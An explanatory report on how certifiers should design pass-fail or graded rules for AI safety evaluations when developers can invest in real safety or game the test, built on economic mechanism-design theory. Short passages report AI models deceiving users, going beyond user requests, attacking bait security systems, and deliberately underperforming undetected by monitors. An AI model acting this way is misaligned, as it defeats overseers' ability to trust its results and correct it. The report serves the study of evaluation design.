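# Pass-fail thresholds or graded scores for AI safety evaluations when developers can invest in their results

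## What a safety evaluation decides and how developers can change its result

An AI safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI model could do, or how reliably the model and its protections prevent harm. AI companies test their own models before release, as do government institutes and outside auditors, and somebody then acts on the results. Developers usually know about a test in advance, know roughly what will score well, and have time and money to prepare.

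Suppose a developer has three months before a refusal test, which gives its model 400 harmful requests and measures the share it refuses. This test is invented, but real ones are much like it. The model refuses 82% in a trial run, and a regulator will allow release at 90% or more. The developer could pay specialists to write thousands of new harmful requests, of the kinds that still get through, and train the model on those. It could collect the test's published questions and train the model to refuse anything worded like them, which is quicker and cheaper. Or it could spend the money on features that customers pay for and risk failing the test. How much it spends, and on what, depends on what it gains from each extra percentage point, which the regulator determines when it writes the rule.

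### Scores, marks and rules

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government AI institutes, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks that an evaluator gives a model. The score is the resulting number, which in the refusal test is the share of harmful requests the model refuses. The score stands for something nobody can observe directly, which the guide calls the measurement construct. In this test, the construct is the model's readiness to refuse harmful requests from real users, however they word them.

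The certifier is whoever sets the rule and acts on the result: a regulator, an auditor, or a developer's own safety board. The term implies more assurance than current tests can give. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, judged the science too young for an outside evaluation to give confident assurance that a system is safe. Certifiers still have to make decisions using the scores they have.

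A certifier's acceptable level is the level of safety above which it would rather approve a model than reject it. Its pass mark is the measured level at which a pass-fail rule switches from reject to approve. The certifier may deliberately set the two at different levels. Suppose its acceptable level is refusing 85% of harmful requests. If the pass mark is also 85%, developers who start lower will improve their models to 85% and stop, leaving the certifier hardly better off than if it had rejected them all. A pass mark of 90% leads them to improve further, but the certifier must then reject a model at 87% that it would have been glad to approve. Developers also have to believe that it will, because if they expect it to relent, they will stop at 87%. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023), an economic model of selection when candidates can improve themselves first,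 distinguishes these two levels and assumes that the certifier commits to its rule before anyone invests.

A pass-fail rule approves every model at or above one fixed mark and rejects every model below it. A graded score has several levels, and a higher level brings a larger reward or a better chance of approval. A random rule approves some results with a probability strictly between zero and one. For the refusal test, the three might look like this:

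| Measured refusal rate | Pass-fail rule | Graded score | Random rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | no release | no release | no release |
| 80% | no release | release to vetted testers | no release |
| 85% | no release | release to business customers | 30% chance of release |
| 90% | release | release to everyone | 60% chance of release |
| 95% | release | release to everyone, fewer inspections | 90% chance of release |

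(The random rule in the table is also a graded one, since the chance climbs with the result. No certifier needs to toss a coin for it, either. A developer facing a review panel whose vote it cannot predict is in much the same position.)

Now suppose that full release is worth enough to pay for ten points of improvement and no more. Under the pass-fail rule, every developer that starts between 80% and 90% improves to exactly 90%. This clustering of results at or just above the threshold is called bunching. A developer at 78% gives up, and one at 93% has no reason to spend anything. Under the graded score, both may find it worthwhile to reach the next grade. But a developer at 82%, which would have improved to 90% under the pass-fail rule, may settle for 85% and release to business customers. The random rule also gives the developer at 93% a reason to keep improving, but it sometimes rejects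 a developer that did everything the certifier hoped for.

### Investment and gaming

So far, every point gained on an evaluation has reflected a real improvement in safety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, start with a classroom example in which a higher score need not reflect real improvement. A student can raise an exam mark by studying the material, learning tricks that work only on that exam format, or cheating. The teacher sees the mark but not the effort behind it.

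Investment is work done before the evaluation that takes money or effort and raises both the measured result and the safety it is meant to measure. Gaming also takes money or effort, but raises only the measured result. On the refusal test, paying specialists to write new harmful requests is investment if the model learns from them to recognise disguised requests, such as one for malware, because it will then refuse them outside the test too. Training on the test's published questions is gaming because it raises the score, but a user who words the request differently still gets the same help as before.

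A developer that cares only about its score will spend its money on whatever raises the score most per dollar. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) formalizes this with a model in which each measured feature has a price and only some features count toward true qualification. If the feature that yields the most points per dollar is one of these, the certifier can simply score candidates by its true standard and let them respond. The problem is harder when gaming yields the most points per dollar.

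Tests of coding and general knowledge show how large the gap can become. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes optimising toward a test using similar questions from training on the test's own questions. To look for signs of the first, it compares scores on 89 programming tasks with scores on slightly altered versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, though the altered tasks may also be somewhat harder. As evidence of the second, it reports that Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in one coding test, with their reference solutions, when its input contained none of them. Counting every leaked question as wrong across 20 tests lowered the model's average from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. This probably overcorrects, because the model could have solved some of those questions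 without having seen them. Leakage may also come from careless filtering of web data as well as from deliberate cheating. The published questions of a refusal test are no harder to copy than those of a coding test.

The obvious defence is a held-out test, which the developer has not seen and could not train toward. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. Kleinberg and Raghavan are less hopeful about secrecy in general, because people learn how an evaluation works by watching its decisions, and insiders learn first.

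Much of what developers do to a model falls between pure investment and pure gaming. In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 on about 7,000 harmful prompts with supportive refusals, covering suicide, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They were not trying to satisfy a certifier. On SORRY-Bench, a public refusal test, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out fell from 17.1% to zero, and it stayed at zero when the testers reworded or translated the requests. They had first removed the 37 test prompts that also appeared in their training data. A certifier using SORRY-Bench alone would have found no failures.

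A model that refuses everything would also get a perfect score on SORRY-Bench, so the team ran a second test, XSTest, which mixes harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe ones that look similar. The trained model refused 3.6% of the harmless prompts, an improvement from 13.2% before training, but it also refused only 17% of the unsafe ones, down from 59%. The same training step therefore made the model better on one refusal test and much worse on another. Different automatic graders marked the two tests, which may explain some of the contrast, but hardly a drop of 42 points. Barmina and colleagues think the model learned to refuse only within the five subjects it was trained on.

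The same doubt applies to scores that companies publish. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for its Astra model on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model past its safeguards), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the gain. Readers cannot tell from the two percentages how much of it would survive attacks that nobody had thought of yet, and OpenAI was still running a new round of attacks when it published the figures.

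### What the result is for

The most drastic use of a result is to allow or bar a release. In September 2026 OpenAI, acting as the certifier of its own model, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

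A result can also trigger stronger safeguards. The AI Security Institute wants evaluators to define in advance which results put a model over a capability threshold, so that crossing it triggers specific protections. OpenAI's framework has such a threshold for cybersecurity, called Critical. A model reaches it if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI concluded that the first Astra met the threshold, strengthened its protections, and released the model with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities.

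Both uses end in a yes-or-no decision about whether to release the model or whether to apply extra safeguards. A company can set several thresholds, one above another, as is common in safety gates, but each one still gives a yes-or-no result.

Informing buyers and the public is different, because nobody has to turn the score into a single decision. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, while the organisations that adopt it want to know whether it can take over particular tasks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the readers of evaluation reports. One buyer may need a refusal rate of 95% while another may accept 80%, and a published score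 serves both. The public can also use a result without a pass mark. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when the company released Astra, reported that the model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

However, how a result is used does not determine whether the rule is a pass-fail threshold or a graded score. A regulator that must say yes or no can still make approval more likely as the score rises, and a body that only informs buyers can publish just a "certified" label, omitting most of its information.

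### When a low score is the good result

A high score is the good result on the refusal test, on other tests of safeguards, and on alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions when it has a chance not to. In one alignment test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the exposed systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Developers want their models to do well on such tests, so gaming one means making a model look better than it is.

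Developers have the opposite incentive in dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model could help with, for example, a cyberattack, because a low score saves the developer considerable expense. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, it expanded its testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed the model's development. A weaker result would have spared OpenAI these measures, but it reported the strong one anyway. Developers can therefore resist the temptation to seek a low score, and they also have a reason to want a high one, since cyber skill sells. Even so, a certifier should not count on every developer to do what OpenAI did.

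Investment on such a test could mean removing material on building attacks from the training data, so that the model really is less able to help. Gaming means making the model look less capable than it is. A developer can do this just by not trying very hard, because scores depend heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do with good prompts, tools and repeated attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The paper concludes that a capability score is only a lower bound. A developer who stopped at 5% could therefore report the score truthfully and still understate what the model can do.

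The model could also underperform on purpose on its own, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart raised this possibility in 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination and wrote a fresh version around 20 recently disclosed flaws. Leaked questions make a model look safer on a refusal test, but on ExploitBench they would make it look more dangerous, which doesn't help a developer hoping to avoid safeguards. From here on, a "higher" or "better" result always means the one that suggests more safety, which is the lower number on a dangerous-capability test.

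### The question

A certifier announces a rule for approving models. Each developer then chooses how much to invest and how much to game the test, weighing the cost against the benefit under that rule. The models are tested, and the certifier uses the rule to decide which ones to approve. The question is which rule makes the approved models safer, given how developers respond.

Augias and Perez-Richet measure safety by adding up each approved model's true distance above the acceptable level, counting rejected models as zero. If the acceptable level is 85%, a rule that approves ten models, all truly at 90%, scores 50. A rule that approves only six of the ten, all truly at 92%, scores 42. Its average approved model is safer, but it rejects four models that were worth approving. Augias and Perez-Richet prove that, on certain assumptions about costs and about where developers start, no random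 rule beats the best pass-fail rule on this measure. The proof also assumes that developers only invest and never game the evaluation. If four of the ten models had reached a measured 90% by gaming and were truly at 75%, the first rule would score minus 10, which is worse than the zero from rejecting all ten.

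## The theorem that favours pass-fail rules

The result that no random rule beats the best pass-fail rule is surprising, because rising approval odds would give even the safest developers a reason to improve. Augias and Perez-Richet had university admissions, research grants and regulatory certificates in mind rather than AI. They posted the paper in 2023 and revised it in 2025. A version titled *Non-Market Screening with Investment* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2024) appeared at a conference on economics and computation.

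### The model

Each developer has a starting level of safety, θ, which is how safe its model is if the developer does nothing more. It can raise the model to a final level t at a cost of γ(t − θ)²/2. A higher γ makes improvement more expensive, and the square means that improving twice as much costs four times as much. The certifier sees t exactly but doesn't see θ, though it knows how common each starting level is.

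On this scale, 0 is the acceptable level. Approving a model at level t is worth t to the certifier, which is a loss if t is negative, and rejecting any model is worth 0. Approval is worth 1 to every developer, however safe its model is.

Before anyone invests, the certifier announces and commits to a rule σ(t), the probability that it will approve a model at level t. Each developer then picks the t that maximises its approval probability minus its cost, σ(t) − γ(t − θ)²/2. A pass-fail rule is the special case in which σ jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark.

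The same σ can represent partial rewards. Suppose a limited release is worth 40% of a full release to both the developer and the certifier. In the formulas, this is the same as a 40% chance of full release, so the theorem applies to graded scores as well as random rules, but only if each grade is worth the same share of a full release to both sides. A release to vetted testers might not meet this condition, because it could bring the developer a tenth of the revenue while exposing the public to far less than a tenth of the risk.

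Since approval is worth 1, no developer will spend more than 1 to get it. Setting γ(t − θ)²/2 equal to 1 gives the largest improvement worth making, the developer's reach, which is √(2/γ), or about 1.41 when γ is 1. Under a pass-fail rule, developers that start below the mark by less than their reach bunch at it. Because γ measures cost relative to the value of approval, a more lucrative release lowers γ and lengthens the reach. If approval brings in twice as much money, the reach is about 1.41 times as long.

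### Where the best pass mark lies

Raising the pass mark a little has two effects. Every developer that was going to rise to the old mark now rises slightly further, which the certifier likes. But the developers at the very edge of their reach give up, and the certifier loses a model at level t for each of them. The best pass mark balances the two:

t · f(θ) = F(t) − F(θ), where θ = t − √(2/γ)

Here F is the share of developers that start below a given level, and f is the density of developers around that level. The left-hand side is the loss from developers that drop out, and the right-hand side is the share of developers that bunch at the mark.

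The certifier gains nothing from approving a model exactly at the acceptable level, 0, so if it raises the pass mark slightly above 0, it loses nothing when some developers drop out. The others in the bunch move up to the new mark. The best pass mark must therefore be above the acceptable level.

The argument so far finds only the best pass-fail rule. Theorem 1 shows that no other rule, including random ones, is better for the certifier. The theorem assumes that the density of starting levels does not rise anywhere from −√(2/γ) upwards, which is the lowest start from which a developer could reach the acceptable level. This means that among developers that could become acceptable, low starting levels are at least as common as high ones.

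### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented and do not come from the paper. Developers are equally likely to start anywhere between −2 and 2, and γ is 1. If the acceptable level on a refusal test is 85%, and a developer would improve by at most ten points to gain approval, one unit is about seven points, so developers start between 71% and 99%.

| Rule | Starting levels that invest | Certifier's value |
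|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at 0 | −1.41 to 0 | 0.50 |
| Pass mark at 1 | −0.41 to 1 | 0.73 |
| Pass mark at 1.41 | 0 to 1.41 | 0.75 |
| Pass mark at 1.8 | 0.39 to 1.8 | 0.73 |
| Approval odds rising evenly from 0 at level 0 to 1 at level 2 | −0.25 to 2 | 0.58 |
| Approval odds rising evenly from 0 at level 0 to 1 at level 1 | −0.5 to 1 | 0.70 |

For a pass mark t between 0 and 2, the certifier's average value across all developers is t√2/4 + (4 − t²)/8. The first term comes from developers that bunch at the mark, and the second from those that were already above it. The total is highest at t = √2, or about 1.41, which would be a pass mark of 95% on the refusal test.

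The density in this example is flat, so it only just satisfies the assumption, and the lowest-starting developer who makes the effort starts exactly at the acceptable level, 0. If more developers started low than high, the best pass mark would be lower and some developers starting below 0 would reach it.

The theorem concerns the best pass-fail rule, and a badly placed pass mark can do worse than a random rule. In this example, a certifier that sets its pass mark at the acceptable level gets 0.50, less than under either random rule in the table. But any pass mark between about 0.8 and 2 beats both random rules, so the certifier does not need to know much about developers' costs to do well here.

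Even the best rule achieves much less safety than would be possible if the certifier could see where each developer started. The certifier could then demand the largest improvement each developer would be willing to make, and its value would be 1.46. The pass mark at 1.41 achieves about half of that.

### Why spreading the odds loses more than it gains

Under the gentler of the two random rules, the chance of approval rises from 0 at level 0 to 1 at level 2. A developer that starts at level 1.5 does nothing under the best pass mark, but under this random rule it rises to level 2, where approval is certain, and the certifier gains half a unit.

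Under the pass-fail rule, a developer that starts at a safety level of 0 raises it to 1.41. Under the random rule, each extra unit of safety adds only 50 percentage points to its chance of passing, so it stops at 0.5, and the certifier rejects it three times out of four. Its average contribution falls from 1.41 to 0.125. A developer that starts at 1 improves to 1.5, slightly further than under the pass-fail rule, but the certifier rejects it a quarter of the time, so it also contributes less on average.

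Across all developers, the random rule gains about 0.05 from those that start above 1.18 and loses about 0.22 from those that start lower. The rule does produce effort at the top, but too few developers start there to offset the losses further down. The density assumption guarantees this result in general because it rules out a concentration of developers near the top.

The proof has to beat every possible rule at once, and the usual method for such problems, which relies on payments between the parties, is not available here. Augias and Perez-Richet begin by ruling out any rule that approves models below the acceptable level, or whose approval odds fall as safety rises. Then they replace the rule with a curve. Expanding the square in a developer's cost shows that its net payoff is γ(u(θ) − θ²/2), where

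u(θ) = the maximum over t of [ θt − t²/2 + σ(t)/γ ]

For any fixed t, the expression in brackets is a straight line in θ with slope t. The maximum of these lines is a convex curve, one that bends only upwards, and its slope at θ is the final level that a developer starting at θ will choose. The curve also gives the developer's approval probability, which is γ(u + u′²/2 − θu′), where u′ is the slope. The certifier's value is the final level times the approval probability, averaged over developers, so choosing a rule amounts to choosing a curve.

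Next they fix the lowest starting level from which any developer invests. If the density never rises, the certifier's value is convex in the curve, so a blend of two curves is never worth more than the better of the two. The search can therefore skip every curve that is a blend of others. The remaining curves, called extreme points, consist of straight pieces and pieces of parabola. Developers on a straight piece all bunch at one level, while those on a parabola stay where they started. Curves of this shape come from staircase rules, under which the approval odds stay flat, jump, and stay flat again.

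That leaves staircases with one step, which are pass-fail rules, and staircases with several. The one-step rule's curve lies on or above the curve of every other staircase that starts from the same developer. Augias and Perez-Richet show that when the density is non-increasing, the certifier's value does not fall as any other staircase starts to move towards the one-step rule. By convexity, moving the whole way changes the value by at least as much as that initial rate of change implies, so one step does at least as well as several. The certifier then only has to choose the height of the pass mark.

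### Costs and scarce approvals

When improvement becomes more expensive, the certifier should lower its pass mark. The paper's example uses an exponential distribution of starting levels, which become about seven times rarer with each unit of safety. Solving the condition for the best mark gives 0.47 when γ is 1, and developers that start as low as −0.94 reach it. If γ rises to 4, the best mark falls to 0.38, but only developers that start above −0.33 can reach it. The certifier therefore approves fewer developers and gets less safety from each. As costs grow without limit, the best mark falls to the acceptable level, because no rule can then get anyone to improve.

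Some developers gain when safety work costs more. A developer that starts at 0.4 has to invest a little to reach a pass mark of 0.47, but nothing once higher costs have lowered the mark to 0.38. For one that starts at −0.3, the bill rises from 0.30 to 0.92. Developers just below a pass mark therefore have some reason to tell the certifier that safety work is expensive even when it isn't.

Pass-fail rules also remain best when the certifier can approve only a limited number of models, perhaps because each one needs a team of inspectors. This limit has the same effect as a higher acceptable level, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. In the worked example, a certifier that can approve only 30% of developers should set its pass mark at 2.21. Every developer that starts above 0.8 then rises to that mark, including those at the top that would otherwise have done nothing. Developers that start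 between 0 and 0.8 are not approved, although their models are acceptable.

If a regulator also counts developers' profits, net of what they spend on improvement, as part of the public good, it should still use a pass-fail rule, but with a lower pass mark. If it gives those profits enough weight, it will approve some models below the acceptable level.

### Rejecting models that are good enough

In the worked example, the certifier announces that it will reject everything below 1.41, although any model above 0 is acceptable to it. If developers believe the threat, the certifier never has to carry it out, because every developer that starts between 0 and 1.41 can afford to reach the mark and does. (A mark set too high is different. At 1.8, developers that start between 0 and 0.39 give up, and the certifier really does reject acceptable models.)

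If developers doubt that the certifier will enforce the pass mark, they will stop investing early, because once investment is over the certifier would rather approve a model at 0.8 than reject it. In this example, a certifier that can't commit and always decides after the fact has an effective pass mark of 0, and its value falls by a third, from 0.75 to 0.50.

Augias and Perez-Richet show that an information intermediary can take the place of this commitment. The intermediary could be an independent tester that shares the certifier's goals and commits in advance to what it will report. It passes models at 1.41 or above, fails the rest, and gives the certifier no scores. The certifier can still accept a failed model, but the models that fail in the worked example lie between −2 and 0 and average −1, so it prefers to reject them. It could not pick out a model at 0.8, which would receive the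 same "fail" as the others. Developers anticipate this and invest just as they would if the certifier had committed to its own decisions, so the certifier does equally well under either commitment in the paper's model.

Only the scores of failed models have to stay hidden. The tester could publish the exact scores of models that pass without changing anything, because the certifier approves all of them anyway.

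The arrangement looks fragile in practice. The certifier must learn about the model only through the tester, but a developer whose model scores 0.8 would be eager to publish that score, and many developers run the same kinds of tests in-house. The tester would also like to see a model at 0.8 approved, so it faces the same temptation it was supposed to remove. Its promise is easiest to keep if the test itself produces only a pass or a fail, because then there is no exact score to leak.

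### When developers form two groups

The theorem depends on the assumption about density, as a second example, also invented for this report, shows. Half of all developers, the laggards, start at 0, and the other half, the leaders, start at 2. Nobody starts in between, and γ is again 1.

A pass mark of 1.41 raises the laggards to 1.41 and leaves the leaders at 2, for an average of 1.71. A pass mark of 3.41 is too high for the laggards to reach but raises the leaders to 3.41, the most they can achieve, and the average is again 1.71. No other pass mark gives a higher average.

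Now suppose the certifier approves models at 1.32 or above with probability 0.87, and models at 2.51 or above for certain. Reaching 1.32 costs a laggard 0.87, which is exactly what that chance of approval is worth to it. A leader can stay at 2 and accept a 13% risk of rejection, or remove that risk by spending 0.13 to reach 2.51. Both are indifferent at these exact levels, so assume they make the effort. Slightly easier terms would make them prefer to, and would barely lower the average. The average is now about 1.83, which is 7% better than any pass-fail rule can manage.

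The random rule wins because the first bit of improvement takes so little investment. A small risk of rejection is enough to move the leaders by half a unit, while the laggards settle slightly lower and lose 13% of their approvals. The rule fails when developers are evenly spread, because those in the middle settle for the lower mark instead of rising to the higher one, but in this example there are no developers in the middle. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) similarly finds, in a related model, that randomization can help when middling ability is scarce compared with low and high ability.

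However, the random rule's advantage depends heavily on the mix of leaders and laggards. It is largest with an even split and shrinks to about 1% when there are three laggards for every leader. With three leaders for every laggard, a pass-fail rule is best again, at a mark of 3.41 that excludes all the laggards. A certifier would have to know the mix fairly well before it could count on gaining anything from random approval.

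In a short note published later the same year, *A Result on Optimal Deterministic Allocation Rules*, Frankel and Kartik (2023) prove that for any distribution of types, some rule without randomness is optimal. They allow the certifier's payoff to depend on almost anything, but they assume that each action is either free to the agent or unavailable, so the distribution can still matter in other settings. A developer deciding whether to hand over a test report that it already has is roughly in the position they assume.

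When actions are free, agents care only about which action gives better odds of passing, not how much better. The certifier can therefore take any random rule, raise every probability above some threshold to 1, and lower every probability below it to 0, without giving any agent a reason to behave differently. With the right threshold, the certifier does at least as well as before.

This argument fails when developers must invest to improve, because the size of the difference motivates them to do the work. In the two-group example, a gap of 13 percentage points motivates the leaders to add an extra half unit. If the 0.87 rose to 1, the leaders would stop at 2, and if it fell to 0, the laggards would give up. Frankel and Kartik's result therefore suits decisions about what developers disclose, while Augias and Perez-Richet's suits decisions about what they build. Only the second result needs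 an assumption about where developers start.

### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

Augias and Perez-Richet call their density condition "selection in the upper tail". Unless starting levels are spread evenly, it requires the most common one to be so low that a developer starting there could barely reach the acceptable level, even by spending the full value of approval. This suits a research grant that most applicants have no hope of winning, but it seems to describe frontier AI poorly. A company that has spent heavily on training a model presumably expects to release it, so starting levels probably peak near or above the acceptable level.

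The theorem's conclusion can still hold when the condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If every developer started at the same level, for example, the condition would fail badly, but a single pass mark set at the highest level they could reach would lead them all to improve as much as they could. A gap in the middle of the distribution of starting levels is more worrying than a peak. Such a gap is plausible if a few developers have worked on safety for years while the rest have only just begun.

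There are also very few frontier developers. The mathematics still works if the distribution describes the certifier's uncertainty about one developer instead of a population. But with so few companies, the certifier may have a good idea of where each one starts, at least from its previous models. It could then set a separate pass mark for each company, which the theorem does not consider, and capture some of the gap between 0.75 and 1.46 in the worked example. A developer that expected this would have a reason to look worse than it is, to get a lower pass mark next time.

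The model also assumes that every developer has the same costs and the same reward for approval. But release may be worth many times as much to a large company as to a small one, so the large company would invest more to pass. A pass mark that makes the large company work hard may then be too high for the small one, which can split developers into two groups even if they all start at the same level.

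Safety also has more than one dimension. A model should refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, but training it to do the first can make it worse at the second. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) studies candidates that must meet two requirements, tested one after the other. It finds that when candidates make real improvements, a certifier can, under a mild condition, select everyone able to qualify, and nobody else, by randomizing the order of the tests and keeping it secret. No fixed order can do this if the two requirements are in tension. Each test still has its own pass mark, so the result doesn't support approving borderline models by lottery, but it does show that randomness can be useful in ways that don't appear when there is only one dimension.

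The proof also assumes that the certifier's value rises in a straight line with safety, so that going from 1 to 2 is worth as much as going from 0 to 1. If the certifier instead cares only whether a model is acceptable, no random rule could improve on a pass mark at the acceptable level, because that mark already gets every developer that can reach it to do so. More generally, the less the certifier values extra safety at the top, the less it can gain from a random rule, whose main attraction is the effort it draws from leaders. A certifier worried about catastrophes might value extra safety at the top more than safety lower down, if the safest models are also the most capable and the most widely used. The proof does not extend to that case.

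The hardest assumption to defend is that developers never game the evaluation. In the worked example, two-thirds of the certifier's value comes from models that rise to the pass mark. The certifier is even more exposed with the exponential distribution, because nine in ten of the developers that rise to the mark start below the acceptable level. If they rose by training on published test questions, a certifier using the theorem's pass mark would approve mostly unsafe models. Augias and Perez-Richet leave the combination of investment and gaming to future work, and they note that random rules are best in some theoretical models where candidates can only fake their results.

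## When the score can rise without the model becoming safer

If developers only game the evaluation, no rule can make a model safer, and the certifier can only try to tell the acceptable models from the rest. In the worked example, where developers start anywhere between −2 and 2 and the best pass mark is 1.41, suppose that the same spending now raises a model's score without making it safer. Every developer that starts between 0 and 1.41 still raises its score to the pass mark, and no developer that starts below 0 can afford to. The certifier therefore approves exactly the models it would approve if it could see their true safety. The certifier's value falls from 0.75 to 0.50 because no model has become safer, but no other rule could achieve more than 0.50.

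A pass-fail rule can therefore survive gaming. But the right pass mark may be different, and the rule breaks down when gaming is cheap.

### A pass mark just out of reach

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) analyzes the general case. One of its examples is a car maker that programs engines to run cleaner during an emissions test than on the road. In AI terms, each model has a true level s, and its developer can secretly make it perform on the test like a model of level t without changing s. This costs the developer more the further t is from s. As before, the certifier gains s from each model it approves and nothing from a model it rejects.

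If gaming is expensive enough, the certifier should set the pass mark so far above the acceptable level that a developer starting at 0 would have to spend the full value of approval to reach it. Developers below 0 would have to spend even more, so they don't try. In the earlier exponential example, this puts the mark at 1.41, compared with 0.47 for investment. A certifier that mistakes gaming for investment would set its mark almost one unit too low.

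Developers with acceptable models that start below the pass mark also have to game the test. Perez-Richet and Skreta call gaming "productive falsification" when it raises the approval chances of acceptable models and leaves those of the others unchanged. They prove that the best tests always involve it. If the certifier approved every score above 0, a developer starting at −0.1 could pass with very little gaming. A higher mark keeps that developer out, but it also forces a developer starting at 0.1 to game the test even though its model is already acceptable.

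In one of the paper's examples, gaming takes away more than half of what developers would gain if nobody could game. The certifier loses nothing in the paper's model, but engineers at a real AI company would spend time raising the test scores of an acceptable AI system when they could be making it safer.

### When gaming is cheap

A certifier can't always exclude developers below the acceptable level by raising the pass mark. A refusal rate, for example, can't exceed 100%, so a developer that can afford to fake a perfect score can pass at any mark.

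Suppose that the scale stops at 2, developers start anywhere between −3 and 2 with equal likelihood, and every unit of gaming costs the same. Approval is again worth 1. The numbers in this table are invented, but the best rules come from the paper's main theorem:

| Cost of one unit of gaming | Certifier's value, best pass-fail rule | Certifier's value, best rule of any kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or more | 0.40 | 0.40 |
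| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1/8 | 0 | 0.17 |

When raising the score by one unit costs 1/3, any developer that starts above −1 can afford to reach the top of the scale. With a pass mark of 2, the certifier approves all of them, including those that start between −1 and 0. The best rule always approves a score of 2 and lowers the probability of approval by 1/3 for each unit below that, so it is 1/3 at a score of 0 and zero at −1.

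A developer at −0.5 could fake a score of 2 at a cost of 0.83, for a profit of 0.17. Leaving its score alone would give it a one-in-six chance of approval, which is worth the same. It therefore has no reason to game, and the certifier rejects it five times out of six. Under the pass-fail rule, the same developer would have gamed and been certain of approval. The random rule deters gaming by giving unsafe developers a small chance of approval if they don't game.

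When gaming costs less than 1/4 per unit, the certifier must also reject some perfect scores at random, because otherwise developers far below the acceptable level would gain by gaming the test. At 1/8 per unit, a score of 2 earns approval only half the time. If gaming is free, every score must have the same chance of approval, so the test is useless.

Under the random rule, developers below 0 don't game the test, so a model that scores −0.5 really is at −0.5, but the certifier must still approve it one time in six. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the certifier doesn't have to commit to this itself if the tester makes the random draw and reports only "approve" or "reject". Random approval may be tolerable for many products, but it is hard to imagine a regulator defending it after a model approved this way had helped someone build a weapon.

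The best rule also depends on how the cost of gaming rises. *Score-based mechanisms* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2024), a preliminary draft, considers costs that rise with the square of how far a developer moves its score, so the first few points cost almost nothing. In its example, developers start between −2 and 1, the highest possible score. When gaming is cheap, the best rule leads every developer above −1/3 to fake a score of 1, so the certifier cannot distinguish models slightly below the acceptable level from those above it. Developers between −1 and −1/3 game part of the way (one at −0.5 reaches 0.25), and their chance of approval rises gradually with their scores.

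### If the certifier can detect gaming

The analysis so far assumes that the certifier doesn't know how much a developer gamed the evaluation, but it might find out, for example from training records. If it could commit to rejecting every developer it caught, gaming would stop. It may be unable to commit to this because it would still want to approve a gamed model that was probably acceptable. In that case, Perez-Richet and Skreta find that adding more grades helps.

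Suppose that 40% of models are at 1 and the rest at −1, and that gaming is free. A developer decides how readily it will game before it knows which kind of model it has. The test has three grades:

| True level | Top grade | Middle grade | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | never |
| −1 | never | 2/9 | 7/9 |

If nobody games, half the models with the middle grade are acceptable, which is just enough for the certifier to approve them. Any gaming adds unacceptable models to that grade, and a certifier that detects this will reject the whole grade. The developer would lose so many middle-grade approvals that gaming isn't worthwhile. The certifier gets two-thirds of the value it would get if it knew which models were acceptable, whereas without detection the test would be worthless.

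The best test in this two-level setting has a continuous range of passing grades. It always secures at least half of the value achievable with full knowledge, even when gaming is free. The case for a graded score is much stronger here, but only if the certifier can see how developers prepared.

A certifier can also keep testing until it is satisfied. In *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026), the certifier can approve, reject, or extend probation at each moment, and the developer of a bad model can fake the evidence. To deter faking, the certifier has to limit how intensively it tests. If it can't commit to its future actions, it mostly uses tests that can produce only a pass or only a failure, and it approves after a pass and rejects after a failure. A certifier that can commit keeps the same test throughout, even when it is nearly sure whether the model is good.

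### Reacting less steeply to a score

A certifier that decides how widely to release a model, rather than whether to release it at all, can also choose how strongly that decision depends on the score. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies this choice in a linear model:

x = θ + mβg

y = βx + β₀

Here θ is the model's true safety, x is its score, and y is the certifier's decision, which should be as close to θ as possible. Developers differ in their gaming ability, g, and m measures how easy the test is to game. The slope β is how much y changes for each extra point of x. Developers game in proportion to β because a larger β makes each point worth more.

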